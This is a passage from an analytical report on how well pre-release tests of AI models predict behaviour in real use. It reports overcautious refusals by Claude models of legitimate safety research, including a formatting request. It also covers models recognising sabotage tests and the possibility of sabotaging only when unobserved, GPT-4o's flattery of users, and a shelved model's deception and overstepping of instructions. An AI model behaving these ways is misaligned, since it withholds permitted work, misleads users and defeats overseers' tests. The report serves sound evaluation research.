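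The researchers examined separately whether the environment or the task revealed that a session was a test. They reran ordinary programming tasks from their own staff's work in the simulated environment. The Claude models could barely distinguish these sessions from the real ones, with a best score of 62% where guessing gives 50%. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more reliably, often because the work was unusually sensitive. A more realistic environment can't remove that clue. But if real work of the same kind would make a model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test may still indicate how it would behave in use.

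Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few sessions, but people reviewed some of these and found only false alarms. With its reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning. They acknowledge that a model would have passed if it sabotaged research only when confident of not getting caught. The result is therefore modest evidence of good behaviour by these models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

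A less expected result of the test was that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate. Ordinary use gives this finding some support. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice in the institute's daily work, once when a researcher wanted help formatting the descriptions of the test scenarios.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. It agreed with people too readily, even when that meant validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

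OpenAI's update had done well in tests without users and in an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. The company gave more weight to the users' approval and completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April it could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

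The A/B test had many of the strengths recommended in earlier sections, including real users and ordinary conditions. It failed because it measured approval, which was a poor substitute for what OpenAI wanted to know, since people often like replies that agree with them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, so the same kind of feedback probably helped cause the flattery and then hide it. A larger A/B test with the same measures would have made the company more confident without exposing the problem.

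OpenAI also thought that several changes had together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. It promised to test for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. Testers' unease will sometimes be a false alarm, though, so a company that acts on it will delay some harmless updates.

### How far the comparison with decision aids holds

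Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare most current AI testing to clinical trials and argue that AI evaluation also needs something like epidemiology. But most AI benchmarks provide weaker evidence than a clinical trial does. A trial gives a treatment to real patients and measures what happens to them, while most benchmarks involve no users. They are closer to an accuracy test on past records. In the previous section's invented example, passing such a test raised a buyer's confidence only from 40% to 50%.

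Several lessons from decision aids do apply to testing AI systems. Results depend on the users, since people seeking medical advice did worse with language models than simulated patients did. Results also depend on the setting, since a difference in software was enough to make the forecast for calculator hacking wrong. The GPT-4o update shows that even a test with real users can mislead when it measures a substitute for the outcome of interest.

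Rare, severe harms are a much bigger concern for general AI systems than for most of the aids in the earlier sections. OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a case. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Tests in which experts search for failures are better at finding such cases, but they can't measure how often the failures will occur in use. Finding nothing doesn't prove the model is safe, because the experts may have looked in the wrong places.

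Developers also replace AI models faster than anyone can run a long trial. OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 within about seven months. The Veterans roll-out of polyp-detection software began in 2022, and its results appeared in 2026. A chatbot study that took as long would describe a model that its maker had since replaced several times. But a popular chatbot produces enough replies in a few days to measure common kinds of misbehaviour precisely, while no hospital has enough sepsis deaths in that time to measure them as precisely.

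The third difference is that some AI systems act without human review. People who override a decision aid reject some good advice, but they also catch some errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases. If a person reviews its advice and rejects half of the errors, the rest lead to wrong actions in 1% of cases. If the system acts alone, all 2% do. Tests may therefore predict the benefits of a system that acts alone better than those of a decision aid, but any mistake the tests miss will do more damage.

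### Releases that never happen

A company that cancels a release because of a bad test result can lose the chance to check that result against real use. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety head Saachi Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one about staying within authorised limits and one about reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

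When a company blocks a model because of its test results, the decision may well be right, but nobody learns how the model would have behaved with the public. Suppose the company tests 20 models and blocks five, three of which would have caused serious harm and two of which would not. It can count the failures among the 15 it released, but it can't discover that two of the blocks were unnecessary. Since it sees its mistakes only among the models it released, it can only learn that its tests should be stricter. That may be acceptable if one harmful release would be far worse than two unnecessary blocks.

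When a company blocks a model's release, it can't see how the model would have behaved in use. Bail researchers had the same problem with jailed defendants, but they could learn from similar defendants whom more lenient judges released. AI companies have no close equivalent, since no second company will release the blocked model. They can still check whether released models with worse test scores misbehaved more in use. If they did, the test deserves more trust when it blocks a model, although the blocked model's score will usually be worse than any the company has been able to check.

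### Problems with data from use

Companies that want to learn from released models must also avoid reading too much into the data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their test mileage and each disengagement, when a car left self-driving mode. People have used the reports to rank the companies, although the state says they are not meant for that.

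Suppose one company drives 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads with 10 disengagements, and another drives 50,000 miles in a busy city with 20. The second company's rate is four times as high, but its cars may be as good or better. Federal crash reports are even harder to compare, because they don't include the number of miles driven, may contain unverified information and sometimes describe the same crash more than once. A company with more cars can report more crashes even if each car is safer.

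A study of Waymo's driverless cars avoided part of this problem by comparing their crashes over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. The comparison still depends on how closely the roads and conditions match, and severe crashes are so rare that detecting a difference can take hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo also held the detailed mileage data. Lin and colleagues don't think this makes company studies invalid, but they want the methods to be open and independent researchers to repeat the analysis where possible.

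Counts of chatbot incidents have the same weaknesses. A popular model will generate more complaints than an obscure one, and a company that searches its records carefully will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also risky, because in the OpenAI study, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. An apparent improvement could therefore come from the time of year or a change in the company's instructions to the model, rather than from the new model itself.

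### Practical options and their costs

Companies could publish numerical forecasts before each release and score them afterwards, so that outsiders can see whether their tests deserve trust. The score should compare each forecast with a prediction of no change from the last model, because a forecast can look accurate merely by repeating that model's rates. Companies would have to freeze their grading methods as well as their numbers, and report any later corrections, as Williams and colleagues did. Public misses would be embarrassing, which might tempt companies to forecast only easy categories or to predict high rates so that the results look good. A fixed list of categories and a penalty for errors in both directions would reduce that temptation. These forecasts still wouldn't cover very rare harms.

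A randomised release would give a clearer comparison between models. The company would give the new model to a small random group of users and keep the rest on the old one during the same weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 10 to 20 per 100,000 replies, it would need about 235,000 replies from each group, and somewhat more because replies to the same user resemble each other. A large chatbot company could collect that many quickly. Detecting a rise from one to two per ten million would take about 235 million replies from each group. The users who get the new model bear the risk, while everyone else waits for any improvement. The company must also be able to withdraw the model, which is impossible once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

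Some companies already release models in stages, but they select the early users instead of picking them at random. Android Central reports that at launch OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to defensive security tasks, such as reviewing code, and planned to give trusted users more advanced abilities later. Futurum Group reports that Anthropic and Google also reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted users. This probably reduces misuse, but trusted security experts will behave differently from the general public, so the results of their use are weak evidence about what would happen after a wider release.

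Schwartz and Waters propose tests in which large online panels of people use commercial AI systems for set tasks. Before release, such panels could reveal mistakes that simulated users don't make. But they cost more than automated tests, and the tasks would be stand-ins for real ones, especially where real mistakes could hurt someone.

Outsiders could check companies' forecasts only if they had access to suitable conversations. Williams and colleagues tried their method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Public data are therefore useful for a rough check, but they are old, and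 nobody knows how well they would work for other companies' models or for agents that act on computers.

Access to recent private conversations would allow a better check, but people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. A company could instead let auditors run their own graders inside its systems and take away only the totals. That would protect users better than handing over the conversations, but the company would have to provide staff time and computing power, and the auditors would still have to confirm that the company had given them a fair sample.
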